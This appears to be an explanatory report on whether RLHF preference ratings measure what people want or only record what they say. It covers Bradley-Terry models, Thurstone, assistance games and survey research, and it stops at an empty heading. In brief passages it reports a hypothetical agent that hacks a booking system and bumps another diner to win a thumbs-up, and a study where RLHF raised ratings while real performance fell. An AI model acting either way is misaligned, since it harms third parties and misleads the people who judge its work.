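# Does human preference data measure what people want, or only record what they say?

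## How human ratings become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A rater (papers also say annotator or labeler) looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The recorded judgments are called preference data, or ratings for short. After collecting many thousands of them, developers adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones raters picked.

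The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One replied in neat rhymed couplets, the other in looser verse. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no right answer that anyone can look up, but developers still want their systems to write the better one.

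### From a choice to a score

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to continue text. Lambert shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then with calendar trivia and fragments of web pages. Developers therefore first train the model on example questions with good answers, until it answers questions without running on into unrelated text. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this the standard first stage of a three-stage process in 2022, and developers introduce human ratings in the second.

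Developers have the model write two answers to a prompt (a user's request) and ask a rater to choose between them. Some also let raters mark a tie or report how strong their preference is; Anthropic's early rating pages used an eight-point scale. In his course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert says that in practice almost everyone reduces each record to one chosen and one rejected answer, so the training data no longer distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones.

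A few people cannot score the millions of answers that a system writes during training, so the developers build a reward model to do it. They take a language model, usually a copy of the one they are training, and change its last layer so that it gives a single number for any prompt and answer. They then fit it to all of the raters' choices. In the third stage, the system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters' choices affect this stage only through the reward model's scores.

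*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists direct preference optimization among the main alternatives. This method expresses the reward in terms of the system's own probabilities for each answer, so developers can train the system directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

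That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a latent reward r, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring response has about an 88% chance, and if they differ by 5, more than 99%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to forecast who will win.

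To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice they minimize a loss, a penalty that they add up over all the ratings:

loss for one rating = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The penalty is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and larger when the rejected answer scores higher.

Take the goldfish poems, call the rhymed one A, and suppose that 100 ratings come in, 70 for A and 30 for B. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The total loss is −70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln σ(−d), and it is lowest where 70(1 − σ(d)) = 30σ(d). That gives σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A gap of zero would cost 69.3 in total and the fitted gap costs 61.1. A gap of 3, which amounts to a 95% forecast for A, would cost 94.9, because the 30 votes for B count heavily against so confident a forecast. (Real collections seldom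 hold 100 ratings of one pair. The network has to generalize from similar pairs, but the arithmetic it approximates is this.)

The fit determines only the gap between scores. Scores of 100.85 and 100 match the ratings as well as scores of 0.85 and 0 do because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, since raters compare answers to the same prompt. Two excellent poems can therefore have the same 0.85 gap as two terrible ones.

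### What a 70% majority can mean

Different situations can produce the same 70–30 split. Perhaps everyone who rated the poems would prefer A given time and attention, and the other 30 ratings are slips by people who skimmed or clicked the wrong button. Or perhaps one person gave all 100 ratings over several weeks, sincerely preferring the couplets in some moods and the looser verse in others. Preferences can shift even within a single sitting. Lambert mentions shifts as a rater works through many examples, which training nonetheless treats as independent.

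It could also be that 100 people answered once each, and 70 of them like rhyme while 30 can't stand it. None of them made a mistake or wavered, and a second round would give 70 to 30 again. Or most raters may have had no view about the poems and chose A because the page showed it on the left in a cleaner layout. If A and B switched places, the majority would choose B. Lambert notes that research on human-computer interaction has found that display influences choice.

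The loss depends on these ratings only through the two counts, 70 and 30, so the fitted gap is 0.85 in every one of these cases, and the formula fits them all equally well. But what a developer should do with that number depends on the case. If the 30 votes were mistakes, it makes sense to train towards couplets. If the population is split, a system that always writes couplets will give three in ten readers a poem they dislike, and it might do better to ask first. If the page layout produced the split, the 0.85 measures the layout's effect on the votes.

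More information distinguishes some of these cases. Showing the pair in both orders reveals whether position affects the choice, and recording who gave each rating reveals whether raters are split. It is harder to say what information would show whether the person who wavers has a settled taste in poems that each answer reveals imperfectly, or no settled taste beyond those answers.

The measurement view holds that a rating is fallible evidence of what someone wants. On this view, a rater wants something from a goldfish poem, and may or may not click on the poem that best provides it. The report view holds that a rating is a response given in a particular context (this pairing, this screen, this afternoon), with no further fact behind it that training could recover. The response is real and may be quite predictable, but even a reward model that predicts it perfectly captures only how people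 respond, because there is nothing deeper to capture. Both names are this report's own labels, and many authors who rely on one view or the other never state it.

The usual account of the Bradley-Terry model treats choices as measurements. Lambert writes that each item has a latent strength and that the observed choices are "a noisy reflection" of it. The calculation doesn't depend on this interpretation. Someone who holds the report view can use the same formula and loss to predict clicks, and will get the same 0.85.

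The theory of rational choice doesn't settle the question either. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number per outcome can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet four conditions. The person can rank any two options, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further requirements about gambles. Lambert says that RLHF relies on this result to justify a single-number reward, but that "essentially none" of the conditions hold there, because preferences change over time, depend on framing, combine many qualities and are sometimes circular. He is summarizing existing research and doesn't report how often each condition fails.

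Circular preferences, at least, can be detected in the data. Suppose that 70% of ratings favour poem A over B, 70% favour B over C, and 70% favour C over A. To match these ratings, the Bradley-Terry model would need a score gap of about 0.85 for each pair, but the three gaps around a circle must sum to zero. The model's best fit gives all three poems the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each comparison. Ratings can therefore contradict the model once there are three answers to compare. Ratings that fit the model still don't settle whether they measure what people want or only record what they say, because responses can be orderly without measuring anything.

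### Reliability, validity and a hidden score

People who build instruments distinguish reliability, which is whether measurements repeat, from validity, which is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same number when someone steps off and back on. Its validity depends on what the owner wants to know. It may be an excellent gauge of weight, but an owner who uses it to gauge health gets a repeatable measurement of something else, and more weighings won't fix that.

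Raters who always pick the longer answer are reliable, because they choose the same way when researchers ask again. To show that ratings are valid, researchers need independent evidence of what the ratings are supposed to measure. On the view that ratings only record what people say, there is nothing further to measure, though researchers can still ask whether the recorded choice is the one the rater meant to click.

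*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) launched the modern method. The researchers trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They had access to the game's score but hid it from the agents. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted to maximise its predicted reward, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a network refitted its reward estimate to all the comparisons so far. The raters were mostly contractors, who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds over each pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these much more consistently than absolute scores. Raters could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say that the clips were impossible to compare, in which case the researchers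 left the answer out of the data.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" takes the measurement view, treating the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". It also assumes that 10% of answers are random, because raters have some constant chance of making a mistake even when one clip is plainly better. Under the same assumption, the fitted gap between the goldfish poems rises from 0.85 to 0.96. The ratings are still 70 and 30, so the increase comes entirely from the researchers' assumption about how often raters make mistakes.

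Every benchmark task had a true score, so Christiano and colleagues could check how well the ratings tracked it. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. The team also tested an artificial rater that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human answers were typically 50 to 100% as efficient as the artificial rater's. People did better than the artificial rater on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because they had been told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. With 5,500 human comparisons, most Atari agents improved substantially, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

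This is good evidence that ratings can measure something, but here they measured success at a task that somebody else had described to the raters, who presumably had no preference of their own about how a simulated ant should walk. The same paper also went beyond tasks with a score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. There was no hidden score to check the backflips against, so the researchers judged them by watching the video. Ratings of a goldfish poem are even harder to check, because two people who agree on what a backflip is may still disagree about what makes a poem good.

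### Where developers still use human ratings

Since then developers have moved much of the work that has a checkable answer away from raters, leaving them mainly the work that doesn't. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a sum is right or code runs, and the result is the reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that this is the main stage in training Nvidia's model of that name. A second stage covers software engineering, and RLHF comes third, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. Lambert similarly says that preference training now deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

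AI judges do some of this rating alongside people. Some developers replace human choices with an AI system's choices, because human choices are slow to collect. Others write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the result depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks that can't be checked automatically.

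AI judges are often trained on human choices as well. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a judge on its HelpSteer3 preference dataset, some of the comparisons that visitors make on the public site Arena, and synthetic safety data. It then used the judge as the reward in RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows much the same method, and its judge first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites findings that judges of this kind generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models and are less prone to reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score well without being good. Such a pipeline may not use the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge still learns much of its standard from recorded human choices, so it still matters whether those choices reflect what people want or only what they say.

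Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) says that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. The model's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and adds that the company may train on chats that users give feedback on, for instance with the thumbs buttons. The summary does not say how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from other models. Outsiders can seldom find out, because very few open models, Lambert observes, come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

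## The view that ratings measure what people want

A rating can be mistaken only if there is a fact it can get wrong, and on the measurement view that fact is what the rater wants. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind researcher Dragan (2024) said that "people give wrong feedback with respect to what they want". She meant this to hold for one person at one moment, even setting aside differences between people and changes in what they want. Lambert notes that the whole method assumes human preferences exist in some form.

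Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that the view holds as widely as developers suppose. They describe it as assuming that each rater has a preference between the outputs, that the rating task captures that preference, and that combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Someone can accept the first two assumptions and reject the third, so the view doesn't require everybody to want the same thing.

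### Thurstone's handwriting samples

The mathematics goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare two samples of handwriting and don't always give the same answer. He supposed that each sample sets off some reaction in the observer, and declined to say whether the reaction was psychical, neural or chemical. It varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and the observer picks whichever sample produces the stronger reaction this time. Two samples of nearly equal quality will often swap places, while two very different ones rarely will. The frequency of a choice therefore gives a distance between the samples:

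S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the samples' positions on a scale of excellence, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much the reactions to them vary, and r is the correlation between the two reactions (a generous mood may improve both). x₁₂ is the observed proportion of choices, converted into standard deviations. In the simplest version, the reactions vary equally and independently, and the right-hand side becomes 1.41 x₁₂. For the goldfish poems, a 70% majority gives x₁₂ = 0.52 and a gap of 0.74. The Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85 is the same majority in a different unit.

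Thurstone was cautious about what he had measured. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct", and in *Three Psychophysical Laws* he wrote that there can be no objective criterion for whether a judgment of this kind is correct. The proportions measure how often people make the same judgment, whether or not it is a good one. But his law can be tested. If 70% of judgments favour A over B and 70% favour B over C, the two gaps add up to 1.48, and the law predicts that about 85% will favour A over C. (Bradley-Terry predicts 84%.) If an experiment confirms the prediction, the judgments fit a single scale, though the test doesn't show what that scale measures.

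The question became more pressing when Thurstone moved from weights and shades of grey to social values, such as the relative seriousness of offences, because no physical quantity exists to compare those answers with. In *The Measurement of Value* he recalled spending many months on the problem, "longer than I should admit", before he found the equation that he then applied to these values.

Economists developed the same idea into random utility models. A person assigns each option i a utility Uᵢ = vᵢ + εᵢ and chooses the option with the highest utility. The researcher models v from things such as price, and ε covers everything the researcher can't observe. Daniel McFadden recounts in Access Magazine how he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce to make such models practical. His model has the Bradley-Terry form when there are two options and ε follows a particular bell-like distribution.

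Economists interpret ε in two ways, both consistent with the same choices. It may be a passing taste, so that a reader who picks the looser goldfish poem today likes it better today, or it may be a mistake. Suppose the rhymed poem's v is 0.85, the looser poem's is 0, and ε averages zero. If ε is taste, a reader who can choose afresh each time gets 1.20 on average, compared with 0.85 if she always receives the rhymed poem. If ε is error, choosing gets her only 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.59, so she would be better off always receiving the rhymed poem.

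### The rationality parameter

Researchers who build machines to learn from people mostly use a close relative of these models, called Boltzmann-rational choice. It says that a person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

Here r is the reward, meaning how good each option is by the person's own standards, and β is the rationality parameter. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) explains that as β falls towards zero, the person becomes indifferent to reward and picks at random, and that as β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option.

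With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A reward gap of 0.85 produces a 70% majority, and with β = 3 the same gap would produce 93%. But a gap of 0.28 with β = 3 would also produce 70%, because the choices depend only on the product of the two. Developers usually avoid the problem by setting β to 1, so the fitted gap includes the effect of the raters' actual β. A small fitted gap may therefore mean that the answers were about equally good, or that the raters were careless.

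Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this exponential form of error for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula assumes the least about anything else (it has maximum entropy). A wider margin means a lower β. The derivation makes the formula a reasonable default for someone who is trying and sometimes slips, but it is a much worse description of someone drawn towards the wrong answer. With a positive β, the better option is always more likely to be chosen, so the formula can't represent a rater who reliably prefers a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth.

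### What four ratings can show

Suppose that a user wants either short answers or long ones, and that a machine starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. Each rating has an 80% chance of matching what the user wants. (In the Boltzmann formula, β times the reward gap is then about 1.39.) The user gives three ratings in favor of the short answer and one in favor of the long.

If the user wants short answers, the probability of those four ratings is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024. If the user wants long ones, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

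P(short | ratings) = (0.5 × 0.1024) / (0.5 × 0.1024 + 0.5 × 0.0064) ≈ 0.94

The machine now assigns a 94% probability to the user wanting short answers, and it treats the single vote for a long one as probably a mistake.

The 80% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 60%, the same four ratings give a 69% probability that the user wants short answers. At 50%, the ratings are random and the machine learns nothing from them. The figure could even be 20% if, for example, she rates answers on a phone, where short ones look tidier, but wants long ones for work. The probability that she wants short answers would then be about 6%. The agreement between three of the four ratings doesn't show that the figure is high, because a biased rater can be perfectly consistent. More data on her behaviour can't supply the figure on its own either, because it has been proved that the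 same choices fit many combinations of wants and errors.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the slips are independent. If the phone's screen influenced all four ratings, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Dragan recommends that systems track every reward function consistent with the evidence, whereas ordinary RLHF chooses a single best guess. If a user has liked a few emojis, such a system would not conclude that she wants them everywhere. Dragan says this approach does not help when the feedback is systematically biased.

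### Evidence beyond ratings

If a want exists apart from the ratings, other behaviour should give evidence of it too. Jeon and colleagues call a human action a reward-rational choice if a machine can interpret it as a roughly sensible choice given what the person wants. Interpreting the action requires knowing what else the person could have done, and what each alternative would have meant for the machine's behaviour. When someone compares two clips, the alternatives are obvious. When someone hits a robot's off switch, they could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop. Words work in a similar way. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but somebody who wanted it to stand still would presumably have said so.

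Even a pair of shoes lined up by the front door is evidence, because someone took the trouble to put them there. Under this approach, the machine combines all such clues by multiplying the probabilities, as in the four-ratings example. In experiments with simulated tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the machine had little information, and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. They also warn that the machine may make wrong assumptions about which alternatives the person had in mind, and that with a wrong model of the person it may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

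Assistance games turn this into a theory of what the machine should do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. It depends on an unknown quantity θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot's aim is to get the human what she wants while it finds out what that is. (A robot that notices its owner's desire for coffee each morning should fetch some, and shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.)

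One of their examples concerns paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she very slightly prefers paperclips. On her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that began with no idea of θ would infer a strong taste for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, provided the robot understands this as a sign that she values the two about equally. Her choice is then excellent evidence of what she wants, even though it isn't the option she likes best on its own. Someone who treated it as a plain report of her preference among the three options would get θ wrong.

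Fisac and colleagues calculated how much such teaching might help in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot cook one of four recipes and only the person knows which. With β = 5, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time if the person chose actions with the robot's beliefs in mind and the robot interpreted them that way. If the person ignored the robot's uncertainty, the pair succeeded 46% of the time. With β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, about the same as guessing among four recipes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) likewise dropped the assumption of a perfectly rational human, and made larger games solvable.

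The largest assistance game so far, from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), takes place in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house, and the assistant, which can't see the plan, must infer it from the blocks the person places and breaks. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant reduced a simulated partner's building actions from 200 to 158 and increased the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on "the true latent reward function" whatever feedback it gets.

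But in these games θ exists because it is part of the rules. The human learns it at the start, and it never changes. A robot that finds θ has solved a hard inference problem, but its success can't show that a person reading two goldfish poems has a θ of her own.

### Four facts that a rating could measure

So far "what the person wants" has passed for one thing. At least four different facts could fit the phrase.

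The most modest candidate is a rater's present disposition to choose, meaning what she would pick if shown this pair under these conditions. It requires no hidden inner quantity, and statistics can come closest to recovering it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the usual assumption that raters assign rewards internally and nobody observes them. They then give conditions under which recorded choices reveal what raters would choose for pairs they haven't seen. It is enough that the recorded choice is the one this pair would elicit, that every pair has some chance of appearing, and that nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs a rater sees and which answers she likes. Doctors who write their own prompts violate the last condition if they ask about specialist topics and also like jargon. When the conditions hold, the data determine the difference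 between two rewards. But those rewards are whatever numbers predict the choices, so the result concerns only what people would pick.

Measuring a settled desire is more ambitious. Such a desire lasts for months, through changes of mood, and the person would acknowledge it if asked what she wanted. "What people want" can also mean what they would want if informed, which depends on facts they may not have, or what will satisfy them later, which they may be unable to predict.

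Dragan gives an example in which these differ. A user asks an AI agent for a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. The agent hacks the booking system and replaces another diner's name with hers. She sees the reservation and gives it a thumbs-up. The rating is perfect evidence of her present disposition, because she would give the same answer if shown the same screen again. It is misleading evidence of what she would want if informed, because she would object if she knew about the hacking. It may still be an accurate indication of her later satisfaction, since she might have a lovely dinner and never find out.

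In her example of addiction, ratings differ from what the person wants for another reason. Someone who would ideally like to quit gives good ratings to answers that feed the habit and poor ones to answers that discourage it. He may know exactly how the habit harms him, so more information wouldn't correct the ratings. They match what he will choose tonight but misrepresent his settled desire, and probably how he'll feel in a year.

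An accuracy figure such as the 80% above therefore means little unless it is clear which of these facts it refers to. For example, the thumbs-up for the stolen table is 100% accurate about one of them and 0% accurate about another.

### The case for a fact behind the rating

People call their own past choices mistakes. The diner who learns how she got her table would say that her thumbs-up was wrong, and she would want the system to disregard it. Someone who holds the report view can reply that her second verdict is just another response in another context, with no special authority over the first. That reply works for the goldfish poems, because a reader who likes couplets on Monday and free verse on Tuesday has no reason to rank one day's verdict above the other's. But the diner has a reason to rank her second verdict higher, because she gave it knowing a relevant fact that she had lacked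 before, and she can say what that fact was. Her case supports the view that there is a fact about what informed people want, at least where there is something definite to be informed about. Later verdicts like hers could also serve as training data.

A second argument rests on prediction. The Nobel Prize organisation's page *Daniel L. McFadden* notes that McFadden's choice models helped to forecast how many people would use public transport. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise list the power to predict people's actual choices among the marks of a genuine preference. If answers to a questionnaire depended only on the questionnaire and the moment, they should be poor predictors of who takes the train. When they do predict behaviour in a very different setting, something in the person must persist across both. However, ridership forecasts concern groups, whose overall behaviour can stay stable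 while individuals change their choices. Successful prediction is also evidence only of a lasting disposition to choose, which can conflict with what the person most wants. Addiction, for example, makes behaviour highly predictable across settings.

The argument that matters most to designers is that if ratings can't be wrong, a system that earns the best possible ratings can't serve people any better. Dragan mentions an experiment by researchers from Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere, on a task where they knew the true reward. After RLHF, human evaluators rated the system higher although its performance had got worse. The researchers could call this a failure because they had a standard besides the ratings. Designers have good reason to want such a standard for every other task, but that doesn't show that one exists for poems, so this argument gives a motive for adopting the measurement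 view more than evidence that the view is true.

### Checking a quantity that nobody has seen

The fact that nobody has ever observed a latent reward isn't a serious objection by itself, because scientists often infer things they haven't observed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and astronomers in Berlin looked where he predicted and saw Neptune. Some years later he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the orbit without it. Both planets fitted the data they were inferred from, and it took an independent check to show which one existed.

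The cleanest checks on ratings come from tasks with a known answer, such as the hidden Atari scores and the Minecraft plans. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes another such check, this time on demonstrations. Algorithms recovered a known reward function better from people who were trying to show what was good than from people who were simply doing the task. In all of these tasks, though, the experimenters supplied the goal.

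Where no answer key exists, researchers can still run Thurstone's test on new pairs. They can also check for the other signs Ghafouri and colleagues list: the person gives similar answers weeks apart and under equivalent wordings, and the answers fit with related attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues say many ratings of clearly better and clearly worse outputs plausibly reflect stable preferences, and they worry more about contested questions of value. They add that repeat tests can't detect when a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" but the developer had emotional support in mind.

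Agreement between different kinds of behaviour would be stronger evidence. If the user who voted for short answers also trims the long ones before she forwards them, the layout of the rating page can't explain both. But each check tests only some of the things "what people want" could mean. Asking again next month tests for a settled desire, and a follow-up after the dinner tests for later satisfaction. To find out what someone would want if informed, researchers have to supply the missing information and ask again. The diner needs only one sentence of information, but a patient rating a long medical answer could need years of training, and by then she might want different things from her doctor.

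## The view that ratings are subjective reports

A patient who reads two long medical answers may have no preference between them until she is asked to rate them. That would be one reason to think her rating records only what she said. People give other reasons too, and those who view ratings as subjective reports often fail to distinguish three claims that need separate arguments.

The no-preference claim is that a rater often has no preference before she is asked, so her answer has nothing to match. The own-view claim is that she does have a view and her rating expresses it, but there is nothing beyond that view for the rating to get wrong. The decision claim is that a rater who picks an answer is deciding how the system should behave, not describing anything.

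These claims can conflict. A rating can't express an existing view if the rater had none. A rater can also vote against her own taste. A reader who loves crude limericks may still pick a clean poem about a goldfish because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't be crude with strangers. That is a good decision, but it is poor evidence of what she likes.

### Answers from people with no opinion

The best-known evidence for the no-preference claim comes from political surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published results from a panel of American voters who had answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random.

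Converse also found that answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, though they should have agreed less if people were gradually changing their minds. He proposed that a core of people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, where Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less well. Researchers now call these random answers non-attitudes.

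But the same numbers are also consistent with everyone having an opinion. If 30% of people always give the same answer and the other 70% have no opinion and flip a coin, agreement between two interviews is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%, which is Converse's 13 in 20. If instead everyone leans one way and answers in line with that lean about 77% of the time, agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%, and it doesn't fall as the years pass. If the leanings divide evenly, even a third interview can't separate the two explanations, because under both of them 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. A fourth interview would begin to separate them, since 39% would give the same answer every time under the first explanation and 36% under the second.

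Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes, but that surveys measure them badly because the questions are vague. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe the disagreement as a choice between blaming vague minds and blaming vague questions. Converse had anticipated Achen's argument. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted earlier in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it than other people did. Everyone was asked the same questions, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Still, by 1979 Converse was describing opinions as settled to varying degrees, where he had once treated them as either present or absent. *Belief Systems Today*, a review of his legacy, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes.

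### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also contradict themselves systematically. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

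About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If one underlying value determined both answers, the bet they had chosen should have had the higher price. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

The psychologists checked whether careless answers could explain the reversals. Slips should produce reversals in both directions, and the best-fitting model based only on slips predicted that the two would be equally common. But in 42% of the paired responses, people chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, while only 3% showed the reverse pattern.

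Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two tasks direct attention to different features. Because a price is an amount of money, people setting one start from the $16 they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets. In a second experiment, 66 students named the highest price they would pay for a bet, which discourages overpricing, and reversals became less common.

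The effect persisted when people played for real money. In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel. They saw each bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Eleven still reversed a preference at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* then repeated the study with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found reversals there too, even for bets that lose money on average.

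One student chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times, but he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah". A researcher who had collected only his choices, or only his prices, would have found the same ordering every time and might have concluded that he had a settled preference. Repeating one form of a question can't show whether the preference depends on that form.

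Developers collect AI ratings sometimes as choices and sometimes as scores. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments show that two reasonable ways of asking can give opposite answers, but not that this happens when people either choose between two chatbot responses or score each one out of ten. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the finding as people choosing A but rating B higher on a numerical scale. The scale in these experiments was money, though, and Lichtenstein and Slovic cite their own earlier evidence that ratings of a bet's attractiveness followed the odds, just as choices did.

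### Whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a third explanation for unstable survey answers, besides missing opinions and vague wording. They suppose that most people have "considerations", or reasons for favouring either side of an issue. When asked a question, people average over the considerations that are salient at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, though recently used ones are more likely to.

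Their evidence came from a telephone survey about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans, which reached 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. Half of the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the question's key phrases before answering, and about three-quarters of this group showed some sign of conflict on each issue. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

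As expected, people with more one-sided considerations gave steadier answers. Among those who discussed the guaranteed jobs question after answering it, 91% of people whose remarks all pointed the same way gave the same answer in both months, compared with half of those whose remarks were evenly balanced, though there were only seven people in that second group. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted who would change, so many people seem to have felt quite sure each time.

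The theory also explains why an earlier question can change a later answer. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% were willing. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness.

It is harder to show that the considerations cause the answers. People who explain themselves after answering may be justifying what they have just said, and Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlations alone don't prove causation. Other tests gave mixed results. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that changing how a question framed an issue shifted support in two of the four areas he examined, and that including such frames made people's answers only slightly more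 stable. Zaller later judged that the sampling model in his book on the theory was still sound, but thought he had understated the force of opinions that citizens may be unable to articulate when surveyed. If he's right, an unstable answer doesn't prove that the person has no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these findings to AI ratings. They separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from considerations that matter to her. If she gives the same routine greeting wildly different scores, there was probably nothing for her to have a preference about, and they would drop or discount those scores. If she wavers over how an AI system should handle a contested topic, they would improve the question. They accept that comparing two answers on a screen can be a more direct task than answering an abstract question about policy. Survey evidence therefore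 applies best to ratings about values, and only experiments that show raters the same item twice can establish how far it applies.

### "I find this offensive"

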